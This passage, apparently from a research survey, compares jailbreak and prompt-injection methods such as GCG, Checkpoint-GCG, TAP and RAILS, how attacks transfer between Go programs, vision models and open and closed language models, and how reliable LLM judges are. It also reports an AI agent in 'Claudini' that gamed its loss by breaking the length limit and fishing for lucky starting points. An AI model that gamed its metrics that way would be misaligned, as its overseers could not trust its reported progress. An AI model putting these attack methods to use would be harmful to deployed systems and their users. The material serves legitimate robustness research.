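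For other comparisons, they estimated what share of the judged successes were real, then used that share to estimate the chance that each request had at least one real success. If 30% are real, one judged success gives a 30% chance, but ten give about 97%. Many doubtful successes can therefore be strong evidence, provided that the judge's mistakes are not all of the same kind.

After this correction, IHO still outperformed the black-box methods included in the human check, although its estimated success fell most on the more robust model. The check matters because IHO trains on the judge's scores and could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A second automated judge also scored IHO higher than the untrained version of the attack on most victims. The human check did not include GCG, so the white-box comparison in the table still depends on the first judge.

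The threshold for success can also change the size of the gap. The table counts a reply as a success only if the judge scores it above 0.8 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B rises from 53% to 87%, and IHO's from 73% to 100%. On Circuit Breakers, IHO's rises from 62% to 100%, while GCG's rises only from 0% to 7%. IHO leads at both thresholds, but the lower one alone would suggest that it had broken every model completely.

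Agents are easier to assess, because a program can check whether an email was sent or money moved. Hofer and colleagues used a language model as a judge to guide TAP's search, but counted successes with this kind of program. When the judge predicted that an injection would work on Qwen3-4B, it worked only 52.3% of the time. In most of the failures, the agent appeared ready to comply but did not carry out the action. A judge that made fewer such mistakes would probably speed up the black-box search, since TAP would waste less time on attacks that look promising but fail.

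### What training checkpoints add

The best evidence that more access helps comes from an experiment that improved GCG by giving it a better starting point. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied defences that retrain a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the material it reads. Retraining changes the weights gradually, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Early checkpoints are nearly as vulnerable as the original model, and later ones are harder to attack.

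Checkpoint-GCG attacks a series of checkpoints saved during a model's training. It starts with an early checkpoint and uses the attack it finds on each one as the starting point for the next, until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so an attack on one is usually close to an attack on the next. Standard GCG attacks only the finished model, starting from a string unrelated to any successful attack.

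The method closely resembles how Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a curriculum of early KataGo networks. In both cases, versions of the system saved during training gave the attacker a series of easier targets.

Yang and colleagues used Checkpoint-GCG to look for a single string that would work in many different prompts. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called SecAlign, testing whether an injection could make the model answer with a fixed, harmless word. They developed the string on 10 prompts, and it worked on 75.3% of 198 others. Standard GCG's string worked on none of the 198, even with as many total steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used.

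This is close to a controlled test of access, because both attackers used the same basic algorithm and number of steps against the same target, and only one had the checkpoints. Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they attacked prompts one at a time with more varied injected instructions. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of 20 prompts against the same defended model, compared with 15% for standard GCG with the same number of steps. The checkpoints also helped when they replaced GCG with a different search method.

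But white-box access does not normally include checkpoints. Both attackers had the finished model's weights, and the one who had only those weights failed. The experiment therefore shows more directly how a developer's records help an auditor than how released weights help an outsider. Yang and colleagues did find that an attacker can approximate the missing checkpoints if both the original and the defended weights are public. This approach succeeded on 90% of 20 test prompts, but with so few prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

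Later attacks broke these defences without checkpoints. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to break StruQ, an older defence of the same type, in every case they tried. Their search program succeeded in 96% of cases against a 70-billion-parameter model with a newer version of SecAlign. The models and tasks differ too much to show which method was more efficient. Standard GCG had given developers little reason to worry, but the first public results from Yang and colleagues' audit, which used extra access, revealed a real weakness before these attacks confirmed it.

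### AI agents that design attacks

*Claudini* shows that AI agents can now improve white-box attack algorithms by themselves. The work suits automation because a program can compute the attacker's loss after every run. An agent can change the algorithm, run it with a fixed amount of computation, and build on the change if the loss falls, without a person judging each version. The loss can also show progress long before an attack succeeds.

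An attacker who sees only a model's replies has no loss to guide the search. Nasr et al. found that scoring each attempt only as a success or failure would make their search little better than random guessing, because all failed attempts would look equally bad. They instead had another language model rate attempts from 1 to 10. These ratings can guide a search, but they take more computation to produce than a loss and contain the kinds of mistakes that Limbach et al. and Hofer et al. measured.

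An agent told to reduce a measurable loss may do so without improving the attack. In one experiment in *Claudini*, an agent that had run out of real improvements began breaking the limit on the string's length and searching for lucky random starting points. Its loss fell on the example it was working on, but the attacks were no better on new examples. The researchers could detect this because they had hidden some test cases from the agent.

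Black-box attacks also improve when the attacker uses a stronger model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the writer of universal injections, the success rate against Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2% with no change in access to the victim. An attacker can get that kind of improvement whether or not the victim's weights are public.

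## Whether exploits carry over between game agents and between vision models

Experiments with games and images give mixed evidence on how often exploits transfer. The program that learned to beat KataGo wins only a few percent of its games against other strong Go programs, but a person who studied its trick beat one of those programs in most games. Images altered to fool open image networks now fool commercial models more than half the time. However, researchers who tried to transfer image jailbreaks between open models almost always failed.

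### How to count transfer

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures to fool a surrogate. With method A, 500 of them fool the surrogate, and 200 of those also fool the target. Another 20 fool the target but not the surrogate. The transfer rate is 200/500, or 40%, among the pictures that fooled the surrogate, and 220/1,000, or 22%, among all of them. With method B, 900 pictures fool the surrogate, 270 of those also fool the target, and none of the other 100 do. Its rates are 30% and 27%. Which method looks better therefore depends on which rate is used.

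An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed cares about how often pictures that fool the surrogate also fool the target. They can test pictures privately on the surrogate and send the target only those that worked, which would take an average of 2.5 tries per success with method A and 3.3 with method B. Method B is better for an attacker who wants to fool the target with as many of the 1,000 pictures as possible.

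Either rate also needs a baseline, because the target may sometimes fail without any attack. In one experiment in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a model's replies scored about 40% for harmfulness after a transfer attack. The same model scored about 30% with no attack, so the 40% alone would overstate the attack's success.

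### Why two systems might share a weakness

Developers often train similar networks on similar data for similar goals. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks learn similar maps from inputs to outputs, even if their internal workings differ. If one network gets an input wrong, the others are then likely to get it wrong too.

Andrew Ilyas and other researchers proposed a more specific explanation in 2019. They argued that image classifiers rely partly on features that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the picture. For example, a faint texture that people overlook might be common in photographs of cats. Two classifiers trained on such photographs will probably both learn it, and an attacker who adds the texture to a picture of a dog may fool both.

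Gradients show how much of an attack carries over. If an attacker changes a picture by a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · |*g*| · cos θ

where |*g*| is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The best step of that length would raise the loss by ε · |*g*|, so cos θ is the share of the possible damage that the attacker achieves. For a random direction in a picture with 150,528 values, cos θ is typically about 1/388 in size. A surrogate with a cos θ of only 0.1 is a poor substitute for the target's own weights, but a step along its gradient is still about 39 times as effective as a random one.

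These explanations are compatible, since similar data can lead to similar features, and similar features can lead to similar gradients. They also suggest why attackers use several surrogates at once. Averaging the gradients of several networks tends to shrink the components specific to one network while preserving those the networks share.

### The KataGo exploit against other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the difference is weak evidence that Leela Zero is more vulnerable.

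The test put the adversary at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the replies of a different program. A team member, commenting under the online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, wrote that modelling the other programs accurately would have taken a lot of extra software engineering and might not have helped.

Even these low rates are evidence of a shared flaw. By an estimate in the same comment, a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the best 250 players in the world. But this adversary loses to a weak amateur. It also beat Leela Zero and ELF by capturing circular groups, as it had against KataGo.

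A person transferred the exploit much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won 14 of 15 games against a bot on the public server KGS that runs a custom version of KataGo. These wins show that the exploit works on a stranger's copy of KataGo, but they provide little evidence about other programs. Even in the lost game, Pelrine captured the circular group, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, although a top professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

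Leela Zero is a better test of transfer. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine won six of nine games against it when it examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary had faced a Leela Zero that could examine up to 40,000, so the two results are not directly comparable. But Pelrine also won a game in which Leela Zero examined 100,000, so extra search probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the adversary's 6% win rate and Pelrine's 67%.

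### A copied policy and an understood strategy

In the discussion under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a commenter with long experience of Go explains this gap by saying that current neural-network Go programs all badly misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves on the way there. When a program evaluates its position as far ahead, many moves score almost equally well, and programs differ in which of these they choose.

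The adversary has in effect memorised which moves KataGo tends to play. It can leave a move available that would ruin its plan, because KataGo is unlikely to play it. Another program may play that move by chance and save its stones without having detected the threat. The adversary often blunders even after reaching a winning position, and training does not correct these mistakes because KataGo rarely punishes them. Human players who use the exploit almost always remove such chances to escape once they are winning.

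The success rate of an automatically trained attack can therefore greatly understate how widely systems share the underlying flaw. Someone who tested Leela Zero only against the adversary might have thought it fairly safe, but a skilled person could beat it in most games. Pelrine's advantage came partly from watching Leela Zero's replies and adapting, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies.

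Finding the circular trick took about a million training games and a private copy of KataGo, but using it against Leela Zero took only a strong player who understood it and could play ordinary games against the program. Keeping a Go program's weights secret therefore gives little protection against a strategy that people can describe to each other in a few sentences. Exploits that people can't understand, such as a pattern of tiny changes to pixels, can't spread by description.

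### What happened with the closed programs

There is less evidence about closed Go programs. Wang and colleagues write that other people have used the exploit by hand against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed program Fine Art. They don't name the players or say how many games were played. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, also lists Golaxy, a second closed Chinese program, as vulnerable, but doesn't say who established this or how.

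In an earlier comment under the explainer, the team cites a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, Golaxy and Fine Art all misjudge prepared positions that contain circular groups. The team had not yet confirmed this and was trying to get access to Fine Art. It also acknowledges that a program that misjudges a prepared position might still avoid reaching it in a real game. The claim that people have beaten Fine Art this way therefore rests on a brief report by Wang and colleagues. The video is evidence that Golaxy has the same blind spot, but none of these sources documents a win against it.

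### Uneven transfer between versions of KataGo

Even versions of the same program do not share every weakness. Wang and colleagues trained their passing adversary first against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through its training, and then against the latest one. For much of this time, the adversary beat both networks in more than 90% of games. But as it kept training against the latest network, its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%, even though the earlier network is the weaker player.

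The cyclic adversary showed a similar pattern. The version that beat the latest network also did well against the quarter-trained network, but not against an even earlier one. More training against a surrogate can therefore improve an attack on that surrogate while weakening it against other targets. This fits the commenter's view that the adversary memorises one opponent's habits.

### Did convolutional networks cause the shared weakness?

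KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai, Golaxy and Fine Art all use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested in the discussion under the explainer how this could lead to the flaw. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a network has to count the group's liberties, the empty points next to it. A convolutional network could do this by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can keep going round, so that the network counts the same liberties several times.

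Wu also edited positions that KataGo misjudged. When the edit broke the loop, KataGo no longer misjudged the position, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. Under the same account, large, vulnerable loops probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network gains little by learning a more complicated way of counting.

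In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested the role of convolutions by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the program plays about as well as the strongest professionals when it examines 32,768 positions per move. At 65,536 positions per move, it won two of three games against professionals.

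With no extra training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the new program when the program examined only 512 positions per move. After training against the new program, the adversary won 78% of its games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Because of that training, the 78% doesn't measure transfer, but it shows that the new program had the same kind of weakness. Pelrine also beat the program by capturing a circular group.

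Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that trains only against itself may not encounter the positions it misjudges, because its opponent plays the same way. The result is still consistent with the second part of Wu's account, because large loops may be just as rare when a transformer plays itself. If so, the programs share the weakness mainly because they learned from similar games, and a closed program with an unusual design could still have it.

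### From image classifiers to closed multimodal models

An attacker targeting a vision model has no strategy to learn, so the altered picture itself has to fool the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow studied this kind of transfer between classifiers in 2016. In 2017, Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of several surrogate models at once to make transfer more likely.

Researchers now apply the same idea to multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume only black-box access and 16 assume white-box access. Most multimodal models read a picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into lists of numbers for the language model. Many use CLIP, an openly available encoder trained to match pictures with captions. Attackers who can't inspect a closed model's encoder can alter a picture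 until several open encoders represent it much like a different picture, the target image. They hope the closed model's encoder will do the same.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which three closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on a larger scale. It used five open surrogates and 1,000 pairs of images, and changed each colour value by at most 16/255. Each closed model then described the altered image and the target image. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The results include every pair, whether or not the altered image had fooled the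 surrogates.

The attack succeeded in an average of 75.0% of cases against six commercial models and 86.3% against six open ones. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on five newer commercial models and compared their method with two older methods.

| Closed model | Better of the two older methods | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
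| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

All three methods used the same surrogates and the same limit on changes, so the improvement came from a better method, not more access. An older study may therefore have found a low transfer rate because its attack was weak, even though the models shared the vulnerability.

The threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. Across the first six commercial models, 75% of attempts succeeded and the average score for all attempts was 0.60, so the successful attempts averaged at most 0.80, and that only if every failed attempt scored zero. In another example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, an altered picture of a bird only shifted the models' descriptions towards metallic or scissor-like features. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature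 Alignment* (2026) also reports results with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which would exclude many partial successes.

Success rates also depend on the choice of pictures. Jia and colleagues' method succeeded in 85.5% of cases against the same six models on a smaller set of 100 pairs. The two older methods also did about ten percentage points better on this set than on the full one, so the pairs in the smaller set were probably easier.

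### How similar the surrogate has to be

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies agents that must respect a price limit, gives rough figures for how much using several surrogates helps attacks on GPT-4o. Attacks developed on a single surrogate succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate, while attacks developed on both together succeeded 41% of the time. Trying the two single-surrogate attacks in turn could have succeeded at most 29% of the time, so optimising against both at once must have produced a better attack. Adding a third and a fourth surrogate raised the rate only to 45%.

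The same study found that transfer depends on the target's image encoder. An attack that succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder succeeded 39% to 52% of the time on three alternatives. The study describes these figures as preliminary.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) examines similarity more directly. It attacks OpenVLA, a robot-control model built from the open model Prismatic-7B, by adding a patch to what the robot sees. The robot's average success rate was 33.2% with the strongest patch developed on Prismatic and 43.8% with the strongest one developed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same underlying language model but a different image encoder. Patches developed on PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither, did little more damage than random ones. If attackers can work out which open model a company used to build a closed product, that model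 may therefore be an unusually good surrogate.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues expected image jailbreaks to transfer between models because adversarial pictures had transferred between classifiers and text jailbreaks had transferred between language models. They attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. For each attack, they used gradients to find one picture intended to make a model comply with many harmful requests.

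The pictures always worked on the models they were developed against, but transferred little or not at all to others. The transfer rate is therefore the same whether it is calculated over all attempts or only those that worked on the original model. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference. A picture developed against eight models at once worked on all eight, but transferred no better to other models.

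Pictures developed to attack one model transferred only to nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four existing models with the same starting weights. The first was trained on one dataset, and the other three on the same dataset plus additional data. A picture developed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. In another experiment, they developed a picture on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later checkpoints. The effect weakened as training continued and had almost disappeared after three passes. A picture developed on eight very similar models transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth had an extra training stage.

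Attackers of a closed model rarely have eight near-copies of it, so these results suggest that access to ordinary open models helps them much less with image jailbreaks than with making a model misdescribe a picture.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million different images. A string of 20 tokens allows only around 10 to the power of 100. An attacker can therefore easily find an image that works on the surrogate models for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. This would explain why attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

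The attacker's freedom to vary the input can't be the whole explanation, however. Jia and colleagues could set each of an image's 150,528 values to as many as 33 levels, which still allows roughly 10^229,000 pictures, yet their attacks transferred well.

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation based on where the attack acts. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into *H* internal numbers φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second network can rotate both φ(*x*) and *w* and still give exactly the same output for every input. Any change to *x* then affects both networks equally. But if someone adds the most damaging change directly to the first network's internal numbers, and then adds the same change to those of the second, the damage to the second is only cos θ times as large, where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated version. For a random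 rotation, the average size of cos θ is about

√(2 / (π*H*))

With 4,096 internal numbers, this is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Changes to the pictures transferred well from one classifier to another, but changes to the classifiers' internal numbers mostly did not.

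They argue that a picture given to a vision-language model behaves more like a change to internal numbers. A small network called the projector translates the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and each model learns its own translation. No two of the models they compared represented pictures similarly just after this step. Attacks did transfer when they skipped the projector and directly attacked the numbers it passes to the language model. An outsider can't do that to a closed model, which accepts only pictures and text.

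The attacker's goal probably explains why Jia and colleagues got different results, even though their pictures also pass through whatever connects the encoder to the language model. A picture only has to resemble a dog to the encoder to make a model report a dog, because every competent model has learned to turn that resemblance into the word "dog". A jailbreak picture has no such ordinary meaning and works by giving the language model unusual numbers. Another model's projector turns the same picture into different numbers.

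None of these experiments isolates the effect of the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues made a new picture for each target image, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one picture to work for many requests. The two teams also used different surrogates and methods. A cleaner test would compare both goals using the same surrogates, the same limit on image changes and the same closed models.

The failures may also be due to the methods used in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible, and said that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported image jailbreaks that transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate model.

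## Whether attacks on open language models work on closed ones

Image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer even between open models. Text jailbreaks transferred better at first. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed strings of nonsense text on small open models and found that they also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Later researchers found this kind of transfer unreliable. On closed models from 2025, success rates range from under 2% to more than 40%, depending on the model, the attacker's aim and the kind of attack.

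### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues wanted a single string that an attacker could add to any harmful request. They used GCG to search for strings that worked on 25 requests at once. Two searches used the open chat models Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as surrogates, and a third added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They tried the three strings, and a fourth that joined them, on 388 requests. The table shows the share they counted as successes.

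| Closed model | Request alone | Best string from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column describes an attacker with four attempts at each request. PaLM 2's figures are also higher than they would be under the test used for the other models, because Zou and colleagues took eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

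The attacks transferred unevenly, even between models from the same company. Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests, while Claude 1 complied with nearly half. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate greatly improved the attack on Claude 1 but slightly weakened it on GPT-4. Longer searches did not always help. With four surrogates, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, much as the KataGo adversary became less effective against older networks while it trained against the latest one.

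### Doubts about universal strings

These results led many people to believe that a string developed on one model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the GCG searches with the same sets of surrogates, made three strings for each set, and measured how much each string increased the share of requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by the safety classifier Llama-Guard.

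The strings worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the replies that people or other models rate more highly. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack.

Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also used it on GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

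Some of their failures also reflect the limits of GCG more than a lack of transfer. Strings developed on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. If a string barely works on the model it was developed on, its failure on another is weak evidence that the two models have different weaknesses. Luck also mattered, since two of the three strings developed on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful answers from either.

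Meade and colleagues accept that transferable strings exist but claim that GCG does not find them reliably, and they ask researchers to state how many searches they ran. They are also cautious about closed models, because the owner may have quietly patched the model against published strings and outsiders do not know what filters or hidden instructions surround it. An attack that fails on a closed service may therefore have worked on the model but been blocked by a filter.

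### Better attacks on older closed models

Two later methods transferred more often, though they were tested on closed models that are now old. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that GCG places too strict a requirement on the surrogate's reply. GCG searches for a string that makes the reply begin with exact words, but models phrase and lay out their replies differently, so the search favours strings that fit the surrogate's usual style. The team relaxed this requirement, developed each string on 20 requests, tested it on 200, and repeated the experiment three times.

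With Llama-2-7B as the only surrogate, the new method raised the average success rate on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to 80.2%, from 57.3% with the paper's version of GCG. On a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the rate rose from 6.7% to 16.7%. With Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, the new method reached 72.2% on GPT-3.5 and 13.5% on GPT-4. The models therefore have more of a shared weakness than the GCG results showed, but most attempts on GPT-4 still failed.

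*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, an attack that uses no gradients. RAILS changes tokens at random and keeps the change that most improves the surrogates' scores. GCG cannot easily combine gradients from models that divide text into different tokens, but RAILS needs only scores, so it can combine surrogates with different vocabularies. Closed services sometimes expose scores or fine-tuning signals too, which makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear.

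| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Combining surrogates usually helped, but no combination was best for every target. The paper's headline results of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% come from two different sets of surrogates, so an attacker who had to choose one set in advance would do worse on at least one target.

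All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/41, so there were probably 41 test requests. If so, the best result on GPT-4 Turbo was nine successes, and using Llama 2 in place of Llama 3 gave five. That difference is too small to show which set is better. The attacker could try up to 20 strings per request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 1.2% per attempt would be enough to produce the 22.0%.

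The comparison with GCG also needs care because Nurlanov and colleagues describe GCG as a single-attempt method. They report that its transferred strings succeeded on 53.5% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they gave both methods one attempt and equal computation on Llama 2, a basic version of RAILS succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%. Much of RAILS's improvement on Llama 2 came from choosing among many candidate strings after the search rather than from a better search.

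Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *TAO-Attack* that their gradient attack transfers more effectively than earlier ones and that they tested it on both open and closed models.

### Agents and newer closed models

Hofer and colleagues found that prompt injections transferred within a model family but hardly at all between families. They took injections developed with GCG on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on three larger Qwen models and four closed models. The test covered 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and included only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

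| Model running the agent | Single-task success | Universal success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The universal injections kept more of their success on the larger Qwen models. They had to work on many training examples, so they probably depended less on the exact wording of any one prompt. The 7.7% result on Gemini is less certain than the number of trials suggests, because the researchers ran only four universal searches and one unusually good string could account for much of it.

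Each injection contained the attacker's instruction in plain words as well as the optimised text, and the plain instruction may account for some of the success within the Qwen family. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the simulated chat channels and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the other two settings.

Attacking GPT-5 directly worked better than transferring attacks from another model. In the main experiment, transferred GCG injections succeeded in under 1% of trials, while the black-box method TAP, run directly on GPT-5, succeeded in nearly 5%. The approaches that TAP found for Qwen3-4B also mostly failed on GPT-5, so poor transfer was not limited to GCG's nonsense strings. In this experiment, an attacker who could query GPT-5 would have gained little from Qwen3-4B's weights except the chance to work unobserved by the service's owner.

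In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found considerably more transfer with jailbreaks. They trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts, then improved the prompts with two searches that used gradients from Qwen2.5-14B. One search looked for prompts that scored well and kept their score after small changes, while the other favoured places where a small change had a large effect on the score.

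| Target | Stable search | Sensitive search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 36.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 53.1% |
| Yi-6B | 48.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7% | 68.5% |

The three closed models had the lowest rates, with Gemini closest to the open ones. Gemini was also the most vulnerable closed model in Hofer and colleagues' test. But this table includes only one model from each company, and a different version or filter could change the order. Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the closed models' lower rates, and say their experiment can't separate their effects.

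Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded less than 2% of the time in one study and 16% to 26% of the time in the other. Hofer and colleagues tried to make an agent carry out a specific action, while Wu and colleagues sought only a harmful reply, as judged by a language model. The studies also used different surrogates and kinds of text.

The jailbreak prompts also succeeded on 16% to 40% of requests before any optimisation, when tested against eleven open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. A prompt's success on Claude may therefore be due to the model that wrote it, with little contribution from the surrogate's gradients. This matters for judging how much released weights help an attacker, because writing such prompts doesn't require access to any surrogate's internals.

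All these closed models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to exact success rates on today's services.

### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of four open models to explain why suffixes transfer. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, then studied whether each suffix worked on other requests and other models.

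Their analysis relies on a model's refusal direction, which other researchers had described in 2024. To find it, they average the model's activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding *r* to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusals less likely. If *a* is the list of activations for a harmful request and *a*′ is the list after someone adds a string, the string's push away from refusal is

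*a* · *r* − *a*′ · *r*

Suppose there are only two activations and *r* is (1, 0). A string that changes them from (5, 2) to (2, 6) has a push of 5 − 2 = 3. It also moves them sideways by 4, in a direction unrelated to refusal.

Ball and colleagues found that strings with a larger push were more likely to transfer. Sideways movement mattered less, and how much it mattered varied by model. Requests that initially produced only a weak refusal signal were easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a string would carry over from one to the other, explaining at most about 5% of the variation within any model.

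Transfer also depended on direction. Strings from Llama-3.2-1B, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5-3B than strings from Qwen worked on Llama. This may help explain why transfer to closed models is difficult, since an attacker who starts with a small open model and targets a well-defended commercial one is usually going from an easier model to a harder one.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten replies per prompt from each model. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score a judge gave its ten replies. A prompt counted as a success on a model if its best reply scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

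To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If *A* and *B* are the two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, their similarity is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. If the models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure works even when the models have different numbers of activations, because it compares only which prompts are close together.

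For very similar models, a prompt's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. For less similar models, it predicted success well in some cases and poorly in others. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

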